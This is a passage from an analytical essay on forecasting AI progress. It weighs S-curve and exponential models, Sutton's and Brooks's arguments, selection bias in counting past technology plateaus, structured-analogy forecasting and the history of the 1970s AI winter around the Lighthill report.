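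These equations contain no S-curves. Nothing in them has a ceiling, so the model cannot explain why a successor should be ready when an old technology reaches its limit. S-curves also don't automatically add up to an exponential. In the table above, the first method lifts the total to 40 and the second lifts it only to 100. For steady exponential growth, each method's ceiling has to exceed the last by about the same factor, and the methods have to arrive at regular intervals. Kurzweil's chart is evidence that something like this happened in computing over a century, but five technologies in one industry cannot show whether it holds for methods in AI.

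Computation per dollar has grown more slowly since 2001 than Kurzweil's formula implied. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, puts the improvement at about 1.5 times a year over six decades. If that average held from 2001 to 2023, a dollar bought about 7,500 times as much computation at the end as at the start. Kurzweil's formula, which he fitted to 49 machines, gives an improvement of about 2.4 million times over the same years. He was right that growth would continue, but on these figures it did not keep accelerating.

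Modis objects that the whole sequence is the middle of one large S-curve, which applies the logistic formula to the chain instead of to its links. A long run of exponential growth does not rule out a ceiling. When a logistic curve has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, its proportional growth rate has dropped by only 1 percent, too little to see in a scatter of 49 machines. By the midpoint, however, that rate has halved, whereas Kurzweil's doubling times were getting shorter. The proportional growth rate of a single logistic curve never rises, so Modis's account does not fit the computing data up to 2001. It may fit technological change in general better, but that is much harder to measure.

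Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy set some limit on computing, but he expects it not to matter until after this century. The two men therefore disagree about where the limit is, and nobody can determine that from the growth record alone.

An earlier forecast shows that a curve that fits the past can still predict the future badly. According to Fisher and Severini, the historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and in 1904 proposed a general "Law of Acceleration". He later extended it to human thought and predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity".

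### Sutton's lesson and Brooks's reply

Rich Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI methods built on human knowledge have repeatedly stalled and been overtaken by general methods that make use of computation.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton argues that available computing power changes little over the few years of a research project, so researchers improve their programs by building in what people know about the task. This works in the short term, and they find it satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and programs full of special knowledge are often badly suited to using more of it, so their performance levels off. Eventually a simpler approach overtakes them through search (trying out many possibilities) or learning.

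Sutton's first case is chess. The program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. They objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people played. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, though there programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. Sutton sees the same pattern in speech recognition and computer vision.

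This is more useful to a forecaster than Kurzweil's law because it suggests looking for a general method that is still worse than the leading one but improves as computation gets cheaper. It also explains why specialists might miss the successor, since it outperforms the leading method without relying on their knowledge.

Sutton's essay has less clear implications for today's systems, and someone could cite it to support either continued scaling or a coming change of method. Language models use general learning methods and enormous amounts of computation, so they look like the methods that succeeded in his account. He wrote that search and learning seem to scale without limit, which is a reason to doubt that they will need replacing. But language models learn mostly from what people have already written, and Sutton wanted systems that could make discoveries themselves instead of containing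 ours.

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had overlooked how much human ingenuity the winning systems still needed. People designed the structure of convolutional networks, the kind behind the advances in image recognition, so that they could recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also choose the network for each problem and plan its training. When a network lacks a useful ability, such as recognising an object's true colour under different lighting, engineers may try to supply it through huge collections of labelled images. Brooks calls this a sleight of hand, because it only moves the human work from the program to the data.

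These points weaken the slogan more than they weaken the history. Sutton himself mentions that modern vision systems keep convolution and a few other built-in assumptions. He claims only that they need much less built-in knowledge than their predecessors and perform much better, and Brooks does not show otherwise. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a reasonable compromise, building in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, but admitted that there was no obvious way to do that.

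Brooks's objections about money and energy are more serious, because Sutton's explanation depends on cheap computation. Brooks pointed out that only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Moore's law was also slowing, and some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty.

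Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs has still grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. They attribute a factor of about 1.5 a year to better hardware and about 2.5 to larger investment. Sutton was right that researchers would soon have far more computation, but more than two-thirds of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from companies buying more of it rather than from it becoming cheaper.

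That ties his argument to the one about busts. Hardware might keep improving through a funding crash, but investment could not keep growing 2.5-fold a year. If it takes a great deal of computation to show that the next method works, a bust would probably delay it.

### The view in 2026

*From AGI to ASI* considers how AI might develop from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across many kinds of task, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would surpass large organisations of people. A change of paradigm is one of the paper's four possible routes. The others are further scaling, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI research.

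Genewein and colleagues distinguish a paradigm shift from the evolution of the current paradigm, which is to pre-train a large network on human-made data, fine-tune it, and give it extra computation while it works on a problem. They report broad agreement that this is not enough for AGI. Many researchers are already working on missing abilities, such as learning continually after training, but they count that work as evolution. A paradigm shift would be a more drastic change, such as a completely new kind of network or training procedure. They think one is likely to come in response to evolution reaching its limits.

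They don't claim that AI has reached that ceiling. They think progress could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but could equally reach the paradigm's limits by then. Some of their evidence counts against a simple story of plateaus and breakthroughs. The computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 ImageNet performance has fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small changes. On Sutton's argument, they add that simply giving brute-force search more computation fails in nearly all realistic problems, including chess, and that the gains come from searching more efficiently.

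*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a wider group of people who hold this view and calls them "paradigm shift advocates". They think deep learning is a sound foundation but that scaling alone will not produce AGI. The more optimistic expect specific improvements, perhaps a better combination of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, to produce it in the 2030s or 2040s. Others think it will require more radical changes and will not arrive until the 2050s or later. Language models drafted most of the report under the direction of researchers who checked it, so it is more useful as a summary of positions than as independent evidence for any of them.

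Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is the best-known proponent of this view. He argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. His proposed replacement learns abstract representations by observing the world, instead of predicting the next piece of text. In 2024 he said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

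This view differs from the claim that AI has stagnated, because a method can improve steadily for years and still fall short of a distant goal. The RAND paper notes that people on both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising. It suggests watching whether the gains from training runs that cost 10 billion dollars or more carry over to unfamiliar kinds of problem. If they do not, the case for a new method becomes stronger, even if scores on the usual tests keep rising.

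### When the successor comes, and what counts as one

None of these arguments establishes when the next method will arrive. Genewein and colleagues call true paradigm shifts and their effects nearly impossible to predict. Estimates within RAND's camp run from the 2030s to beyond the 2050s, a range too wide to be much use to a forecaster. Fisher and Severini cite the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that a technological transformation was certain although nobody could yet predict the process behind it. He thought the process was "not important", but it matters to someone deciding whether to fund a laboratory next year.

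There is no standard wait between methods. The gap between back-propagation in 1986 and AlexNet in 2012 shows how long one known method took to succeed, and nobody in 1986 could have predicted its length from a trend. Future gaps may also differ because AI systems could help search for new methods. Some who share RAND's view doubt this, arguing that current systems lack the creativity to invent their replacements. If they are wrong, estimates based on past gaps will be too long.

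A second weakness is that people decide afterwards where one method ended and another began. Genewein and colleagues write that over the past year, the training stages after pre-training have started to use as much computation as pre-training, or more. They treat this as part of the current paradigm, but someone else could call it a new S-curve that took over just as pre-training was slowing down. If every recovery counts as a new method, no recovery could contradict the view. To test the view fairly, a forecaster would have to say in advance which measure matters, what would count as a different method and how long the plateau may last.

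The best evidence on this point comes from outside AI. In 2005 the marketing scholars Sood and Tellis used 14 technologies from four markets to test the usual view that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead. They criticized that view for relying on scattered evidence and partly circular definitions. Their data mostly showed long periods of no improvement followed by large jumps. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, and others never did.

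In electric lighting, a method that had plateaued later began improving again. Gas discharge stopped improving for many years and fell behind arc discharge, which got better every few years after it came on the market. The replacement view fits this early period, but after almost twenty years gas discharge improved substantially and regained the lead.

These results support half of the view. Long plateaus did end, so a plateau was poor evidence that progress was over. But the old technology could end its own plateau, so a plateau was also poor evidence that it had reached its limit. Gas discharge, for example, was behind another technology after fifteen flat years but still had room to improve. AI methods may behave differently from commercial products, whose recorded performance can jump because companies release new models at intervals. Still, the finding makes it risky to infer from a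 plateau alone that the current method is exhausted. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) went on to propose a forecasting model called Step And Wait and compared it with rules such as Moore's law.

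## The view that past cases are too few and too selected to guide forecasts

Fisher and Severini trace most disagreement about AI's long-run future to different beliefs about how technology develops. Such beliefs can lead two forecasters to expect different futures even when they agree about what today's AI systems do. If Fisher and Severini are right, arguments from AI winters or S-curves deserve some suspicion, since forecasters may choose the history that fits what they already believe.

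### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini call the two sides transformationalists and skeptics. Transformationalists expect artificial general intelligence to arrive and to change society profoundly. The strong version of their position, held by Vinge and Kurzweil among others, is that this is inevitable, while the weak version is that it is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, holds the weak version, since he makes the outcome depend on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being technically possible.

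Weak skeptics of these expectations, such as Modis, also extrapolate from long-run history but fit a different curve to it. Strong skeptics think nobody can usefully predict technology that far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for instance, limited his analysis of AI's effects to the next ten years.

People who distrust historical analogies have most in common with the strong skeptics, but they don't have to doubt AI itself. Someone can reject every comparison with expert systems or Moore's law and still expect rapid progress, because current systems are improving quickly.

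In Fisher and Severini's account, three questions divide the camps:

1. Can a non-biological intelligence exist, and could people recognise it if it did?
2. Over what span of time can anyone sensibly make predictions about technology?
3. Will technology improve exponentially, improve steadily or stagnate?

They think science cannot prove an answer to any of these. On the third, they compare how fast innovations and bottlenecks (problems that hold up further progress) multiply. Technology stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and takes off if innovations multiply faster.

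The same record can support more than one forecast. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, a field has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep improving at the same pace. A pessimist can conclude that progress will slow once the effort becomes unaffordable, while an optimist can answer that the effort did grow and chips kept improving for decades.

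Even a suitable model can give a poor forecast. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent of the population. The American figure is now about 92 percent and still rising. Modis had called his estimate notional, but adoption should have been an easy case for an S-curve because, unlike the capability of AI systems, a share of the population has a known maximum.

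Fisher and Severini accept that debates over computing plateaus and scarce resources are technical, and that outsiders have good reason to defer to experts on them. Whether AI will stall in the next few years is largely a technical question too. But a forecaster who answers it by citing earlier plateaus is making a historical argument, and the answer will depend on which plateaus the forecaster includes.

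### Which plateaus people remember

Selection can badly distort a base rate drawn from past plateaus, because people mostly cite the ones that ended. If AlexNet had lost, few forecasters would now cite neural networks' years on the margins, from 1986 to 2012, as a plateau. People who argue that plateaus end rarely cite Cyc, which never reached its goals.

Suppose 100 technologies stall and 20 recover. If histories cover nine in ten of the recoveries but only one in ten of the other cases, readers will see 18 recoveries and 8 plateaus that never ended. They will conclude that 69 percent of plateaus end, when the true figure is 20 percent. Reading more histories will not help if they all leave out the same cases.

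Technologies that stalled for good are easy to find. The speed of passenger aircraft rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) explains that drag increases rapidly above this speed, which made faster aircraft impractical for passengers. Concorde flew at about twice the speed of sound, but it went out of service in 2003 without a successor. The plateau in ordinary air travel therefore continued even though a faster method existed.

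The golden age of antibiotic discovery lasted from the 1940s to the 1960s. Discovery then slowed because researchers had already found most of what their existing methods could easily reach. It has not returned to its old pace, and neither has growth in processor clock speeds.

Aircraft and antibiotics appear in the OECD's scenarios for AI in 2030. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) adopted these scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report*, which had advisers from more than 30 countries, and gave each one a historical analogue.

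| Scenario to 2030 | AI systems in 2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025, and still unreliable | Passenger aircraft speed |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants | Antibiotic discovery |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators, able to do many month-long professional tasks | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Equal or superior to people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 as new methods arrived |

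Using information up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues judged all four scenarios plausible but assigned them no probabilities. The analogues cannot provide the probabilities, because each one illustrates an outcome that is already assumed in its scenario. When Hobbs and colleagues discuss whether a stall is likely, they rely mostly on evidence about AI, such as signs of weaker gains from larger models. They also mention that new algorithms might fail to appear, as in past AI "winters", although a winter can happen without a shortage of ideas.

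A list of technologies that stalled is selected too. Aircraft speed and antibiotics are familiar examples because they stopped improving so noticeably, and adding them to a list of recoveries does not produce a fair sample. A fair sample would require defining a plateau in advance and following every technology in a chosen population, whatever happened to it. Sood and Tellis's study is a step in this direction, but it covers commercial products and no AI methods.

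### Counting endings

Some invented numbers show how much the missing cases matter. Suppose a forecaster knows of five plateaus, all of which ended. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from so few cases. If an outcome occurred in s of n cases, the rule gives the probability that it will occur in the next one as

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

When all five of five past plateaus have ended, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 6/7, or about 86 percent, that the next one will end. The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every share of plateaus that end, from none to all, equally likely. After five endings, the weight on a share p is proportional to p⁵, and the average of p with those weights is 6/7.

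Adding five plateaus that did not end changes the rule's estimate to 6/12, or one half, even though the first five cases are the same and the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. Ten cases also leave the true share uncertain. On the same assumptions, there is a 90 percent chance that it lies between about 27 and 73 percent.

A forecaster usually also needs to know when a plateau will end. Suppose that every plateau ends eventually, that plateaus last 15 years on average, and that an ongoing one is equally likely to end in any year, however old it is. The chance that it ends within t years is then

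1 − e^(−t/15)

By this calculation, the chance of a recovery in the next three years is about 18 percent, so even someone certain that every plateau ends should put the odds against it at more than four to one.

The table gives the chance that a plateau will end within the next three years. If only half of all plateaus ever end, the 15-year average applies only to those that do. The chance is then lower, and it falls with time, because a plateau that has already lasted for decades is more likely to be permanent.

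| Age of the plateau | If every plateau ends | If half of plateaus end |
|---|---|---|
| Just begun | 18% | 9% |
| 15 years | 18% | 5% |
| 30 years | 18% | 2% |

An old plateau does not become "overdue" to end in either column. It would be overdue only if plateaus had a typical length, and five cases are far too few to establish one.

Some plateaus that look permanent may not have ended yet. Someone who checked on gas-discharge lighting after fifteen flat years would have wrongly listed its plateau as permanent. If plateaus end at a constant rate, we can estimate that rate from finished and unfinished cases together by dividing the number of endings by the total number of years that all the plateaus have lasted. For example, if five plateaus each ended after 15 years and five others have each lasted 30 years so far, the total is 75 plus 150, or 225 years. Five endings in 225 years is one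 for every 45 years of plateau, which lowers the chance of an ending in the next three years to about 6 percent.

The estimates for three years therefore range from 2 to 18 percent, depending on which cases forecasters include and how they treat them.

### One cause behind several recoveries

Laplace's rule also treats each case as separate evidence. AI's two changes of method are not fully separate, because both depended on cheaper computing. Statistical speech recognition at first needed a mainframe and only later could run on home computers, and deep learning came to depend on graphics chips. Hobbs and colleagues call the growth of models, training data and computation the central driver of progress over the last decade.

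If all five hypothetical recoveries resulted from one long fall in the price of computing, the forecaster has closer to one independent case than to five. Laplace's rule gives a 3/4 probability that the next case will end if two out of two have ended, and 2/3 if one out of one has. The number of independent real cases is hard to determine because cheap computing was not enough by itself. Researchers also had to invent the methods and collect the data, and those working on speech and on images did much of that separately.

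If past plateaus all ended because computing became cheaper, whether it will keep getting cheaper matters more to a forecast than how many plateaus have ended. If it stops getting cheaper, all of those precedents become weak evidence that a new plateau would end.

Better algorithms have steadily reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance, but Hobbs and colleagues say it is uncertain how far these improvements themselves depend on growing computation. If researchers find better methods largely by running bigger experiments, they could find fewer of them just when scaling runs out, which is a problem for anyone who expects a new method to take over at that point.

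Moore's law is an odd precedent for a different reason. Sarma and colleagues recount how it changed from an observation into a target. The American semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for its technology roadmaps, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. Its long run therefore reflects coordination between companies as well as the properties of silicon. AI forecasts may also affect investment, but that wouldn't show that they could sustain a trend in the same way.

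### Structured analogies

A forecaster who still uses analogies can at least look beyond the first convenient one. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, officials treated Milford Haven in Britain as the most comparable site and looked no further. Two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later, the supertanker Sea Empress ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

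Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a procedure to prevent this. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation, if possible with a list of outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogous cases as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
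4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each case for similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

The last step produces the forecast without the expert, because Green and Armstrong assumed that experts know useful things but are bad at combining them.

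They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded answers from experts who recognised them. The results below are averages across the eight conflicts, taken from their earlier working paper, *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004).

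| Source of the forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Experts who thought of one analogy | 38% |
| Experts who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

In 22 cases the experts made forecasts that contradicted the outcomes of their own analogies, and only 25 percent of those forecasts were right. The mechanical rule, applied to the same experts' analogies, was right 45 percent of the time. People may therefore be too quick to decide that a new case, such as AI, is different from past ones.

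The second finding is evidence against tallying cases. When Green and Armstrong pooled all the analogies and chose the outcome that most of them supported, accuracy was 40 percent, compared with 46 percent when they used each expert's closest case. Experts who thought of several analogies tended to forecast better, but weighting all the analogies equally made the forecasts worse. If this carries over to technology, one well-matched episode is a better guide than the most common outcome among winters, plateaus and bubbles.

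It is uncertain whether this result carries over. The test covered only eight situations, and the 60 percent figure is based on just 23 forecasts. Results also varied widely between situations. On the dam, structured analogies were right 92 percent of the time and unaided judgment 50 percent, but on the nurses' dispute structured analogies were right 57 percent of the time and unaided judgment 73 percent. On the takeover bid, both methods did worse than chance. Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to the methods at random. Experts who could think of two or more analogies may have known more, in which case asking someone else for a second analogy would not bring the same improvement.

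AI would be a harder subject because hardly anyone has direct experience of more than one or two changes of method in the field, whereas many people have lived through several pay disputes. Disguising the present situation would also be difficult. The procedure relies on what experts can remember, so it will miss plateaus that never ended if experts have forgotten them. An administrator could recruit people from aviation, drug discovery and other fields where progress slowed, and ask explicitly for cases that never recovered, but nobody has tested whether that would be enough.

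### The record of past AI forecasts

Forecasters can also learn from earlier predictions instead of earlier technologies. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) asked how people had predicted human-level machine intelligence, and whether forecasters should now adjust their views to correct for patterns in those predictions. He examined a view he had encountered, that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped.

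Such a correction is reliable only if the past forecasts behind it resemble the one being corrected. A forecaster who counts both Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction and the promises of the expert-systems companies as "AI hype" is combining a claim about general intelligence with a claim about a software market. Neither is much help in deciding how far to discount a forecast that next year's model will write better code.

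There is some evidence of a pattern in forecasts of artificial general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions, in which they could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to predict that general intelligence was 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were asked. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, but it does not show that general intelligence will never arrive, because a forecaster who always says "in twenty years" may eventually be right.

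Muehlhauser's later study of long-range forecasts in general, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), found it difficult to learn much from past exercises. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and the information needed to check precise ones could be hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. There was usually no simple baseline for comparison either, so a correct forecast might have been an easy one. Simon's prediction was clear enough to be proved wrong, but nobody can tell whether he thought it nearly certain or only a reasonable bet.

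Shorter and narrower forecasts are easier to learn from. Levermore (2023) checked the predictions AI researchers made in a 2016 survey about when particular milestones would become feasible. He took the results as slight evidence that the researchers had been right about which areas would advance fastest. Text generation and coding had progressed faster than they predicted, and game playing and robotics more slowly.

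### What remains without reference classes

Some people therefore give up on historical comparison. CFG, a European think tank, writes that advanced AI is progressing at unprecedented rates and increasingly contributes to its own development, and that these features limit the usefulness of historical analogies. That may be so, but calling the rate of progress unprecedented requires comparing it with that of earlier technologies.

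The best reply to this view is that a forecaster who rejects every reference class can rely only on impressions of the present, which have a poor record as a basis for forecasts. The unaided experts in Green and Armstrong's test barely beat chance. Experts' confidence is not a reliable guide either. *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from INFORMS, a society for operations research, describes a similar test in which experts' high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time and their low-confidence forecasts 41 percent.

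Green and Armstrong retell an experience of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that shows what a reference class can add. While working with a small team on a new school curriculum in Israel, Kahneman asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the education ministry. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such projects how similar teams had done. The colleague said that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought Kahneman's team was probably below average, and it ended up taking eight years.

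The colleague had known all this when he was first asked, but had not used it. Green and Armstrong also cite an experiment in which 123 people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. People who first recalled similar tasks were twice as likely to finish ahead of their own estimate as those who did not.

Those who distrust analogies can measure current systems and extend the trend instead of relying on impressions. But this method also has a reference class, the earlier points on the same curve. It works while the causes of the trend persist, but forecasters get no warning when they stop. Aircraft engineers who extrapolated in 1960 had no such warning, despite thirty years of good data. Expert surveys are also subject to selection effects. Fisher and Severini suspect that the people who answer questions about the arrival of general intelligence are those who already take the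 idea seriously. In the surveys that Bostrom relied on, about 68 percent of respondents came from conferences run by the survey organisers.

So the reply succeeds against a blanket refusal to use history, but it does less to support using the usual list of AI episodes. Kahneman's colleague had a reference class that included the teams that gave up, and the list lacks that kind of coverage. For funding busts, Warren and Gildea's set of roughly 200 buildout booms comes closer, since many of them did not end in a bust. Nobody has compiled a similar set for technical plateaus in AI, so the details of the few well-documented episodes are more informative than their number.

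## What stopped during the AI winters and what continued

Only a halt in research, not a loss of funding, would count as a technical plateau, though histories of AI often treat the two as the same event. Most of the evidence is about money, membership and reputation, and it differs considerably between the 1970s and the years after 1987.

### The usual story of the 1970s

The usual account dates the first AI winter from about 1974 to 1980 and begins in Britain, with James Lighthill's report on AI for the Science Research Council, the country's main funder of university science. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, calls the report's impact seismic and writes that money for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly.

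American funders are then said to have started asking harder questions too. DARPA, originally called ARPA, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together. Most of that money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any promise of specific results. Congress then barred the agency from funding work not directly related to military needs, in a law that Haigh, in Communications of the ACM, dates to 1973. Basic research increasingly became the job of the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, and DARPA's money came with more conditions. Congress acted because it feared, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over universities, so these changes had little to do with whether AI was making progress.

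### Lighthill's commission and his findings

Brian Flowers, the Council's chairman, approached Lighthill in September 1971. According to *LIGHTHILL, (Michael) James*, the Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of Lighthill's papers, Flowers wanted an appreciation of AI that covered "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs". The Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh was pressing it to buy an expensive American computer, the DEC-10. Lighthill, an outsider to the field, spent two months reading and consulting researchers. He charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day (Agar 2020, *What is science for?*).

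Agar also found that the Council had given this supposedly independent report a "preliminary steer". Haigh writes that the Council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in Britain. But Lighthill may not have needed much steering. Agar shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems, which basic AI research was not.

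*Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four scientists. Lighthill sorted AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people at specific tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures
- **B, building robots:** work meant to form a bridge between A and C, including programs that play chess or stack imaginary blocks
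- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system:** models that psychologists and biologists can compare with their data

He thought categories A and C had made respectable progress, though much less than people had hoped. Category B had done so badly that he doubted whether AI was a coherent field.

Lighthill's main technical explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program can choose among ten actions at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans, and a computer ten times faster can look only one step further ahead in the same time. Lighthill observed that programs escaped this problem only when people supplied a great deal of knowledge about the task. The best chess programs played like good county club players, and he credited most of their skill to the people who designed their method of scoring positions.

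He praised Winograd's SHRDLU at length, but noted that a large computer could barely hold a slow conversation about a few blocks on a table. Extending the method to a wider world would run into the same explosion.

In the published survey, Lighthill did not tell the Council to cut any particular grant. He wrote that he was offering no "detailed costed recommendations", and he left out his comments on British projects. But he said it was hard to find good reasons for spending money on category B, and predicted that its failures would make it lose prestige and eventually funding. He expected AI to split up within 25 years, with automation moving closer to engineering and the study of the brain closer to psychology and biology.

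British researchers disagreed about Lighthill's assessment. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that B should stand for basic research, whose aim was to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the other two categories could hardly flourish without it. Michie defended his laboratory and asked for better computers. Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed with Lighthill, as did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked in Michie's department and valued AI mainly as a way to understand the mind. Longuet-Higgins coined the term "cognitive science" in his reply.

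Americans objected too. John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the field's founders, pointed out in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill named many researchers but cited none of their papers. Nils Nilsson, a researcher at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and ten colleagues wrote to Flowers in May 1973.

Lighthill's survey is mixed evidence of technical stagnation. He compared AI with what its researchers had promised in the 1950s and 1960s, and slow progress can look like failure by that standard. He also reported advances, such as the chemistry program Dendral and programming languages that had proved useful well outside AI. His view that programs need detailed knowledge was close to the idea that led AI researchers to expert systems. John McDermott wrote the first versions of one such system, XCON, in the middle of the supposed winter.

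### What happened in Britain afterwards

Britain lost confidence in AI. An introduction to a later online edition of Lighthill and colleagues' text describes the loss as massive and says that it affected the funding body and lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only after a review meeting in September 1982, and became part of the Alvey project.

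Some of Edinburgh's troubles began before the report. Bushell recounts that Richard Gregory, who had handled much of the department's routine administration, left in 1970. His colleagues then quarrelled over who should do that work and who could use the computers, and the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group out of the department.

Lighthill, hardly a neutral judge, claimed in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh, with Michie sidelined. Agar notes that in October of that year Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Evidently, nine years after the report, Edinburgh still had a group worth strengthening, but it was short of resources.

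### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh doubts that the events in Britain caused an international collapse. He thinks the idea of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history, and in Communications of the ACM he gives two sets of figures against it.

Membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, nearly tripled between 1973 and mid-1978. It had doubled between 1969 and 1973, so it grew by roughly 19 percent a year before Lighthill's report and a little over 20 percent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so SIGART's share of its members rose from under 3 percent to 9 percent.

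Haigh also looked at how often "artificial intelligence" appears in Google's collection of digitised books. The phrase became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period most histories describe as a golden age.

AI teaching also expanded. Haigh counts seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977. The ACM's 1968 model computer science degree offered AI only as an advanced option, and the course description suggested that a lecturer might survey achievements to date. By 1978 the recommended AI course covered basic concepts and techniques, and the ACM wanted students to be introduced to Lisp, the main AI language, in a core course.

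The figures are good evidence that the AI community did not shrink, but they don't show that it was thriving technically, since people interested in AI could join SIGART without having produced any results. SIGART's bulletin later described part of the AI world as a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought the research might be relevant to them.

Computing as a whole was also growing quickly. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, according to Haigh's column on the 1980s in Communications of the ACM. That is growth of about 20 percent a year, almost the same as SIGART's. So AI may only have kept its share of a fast-growing subject, although it grew much faster than the ACM.

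Counting mentions in books has a different weakness, because critics mention AI too. Several books attacking AI's promises came out in this period and would have raised the count. Neither measure provides much evidence about Britain, where the usual account of the AI winters is strongest.

### What the insiders remember

AI researchers who have written histories of their field, such as Nilsson and Michael Wooldridge, organize their accounts around changes in government funding. They have good reason to, since AI had few sponsors, needed expensive computers and had produced little that companies would buy. A decision at one agency could therefore end a project.

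Some leading laboratories did lose funding. Peter Hart, one of the inventors of a widely used search method called A*, worked on a robot project at SRI until its ARPA funding ended. Speech research also lost funding, in the cuts mentioned at the 1984 panel. Such losses could matter more than growth in SIGART membership. If a few laboratories received 70 percent of AI funding and their funding fell by 40 percent, the total would fall by about a fifth even if funding everywhere else grew by a quarter. The number of people interested in AI could still triple at the same time.

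These laboratories were also unusually influential in research. The seven textbooks Haigh discusses had eight authors, all with degrees from MIT or Stanford, so trouble at these laboratories could have slowed the whole field.

Lighthill's diagnosis also has technical support from within the field. Wooldridge recalls that when researchers applied the new theory of computational complexity to planning, learning and reasoning, nearly all the key problems turned out to be NP-complete or worse. Nobody knows a method for solving such problems that avoids an explosion in running time in the hardest cases.

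Haigh answers that people from the famous laboratories were the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs, so their experience came to be taken as the history of the whole field. This selection effect is plausible, and Nilsson, who had protested to Flowers, was close to the events. But the effect explains why people might exaggerate the cuts and does not show that the cuts were small.

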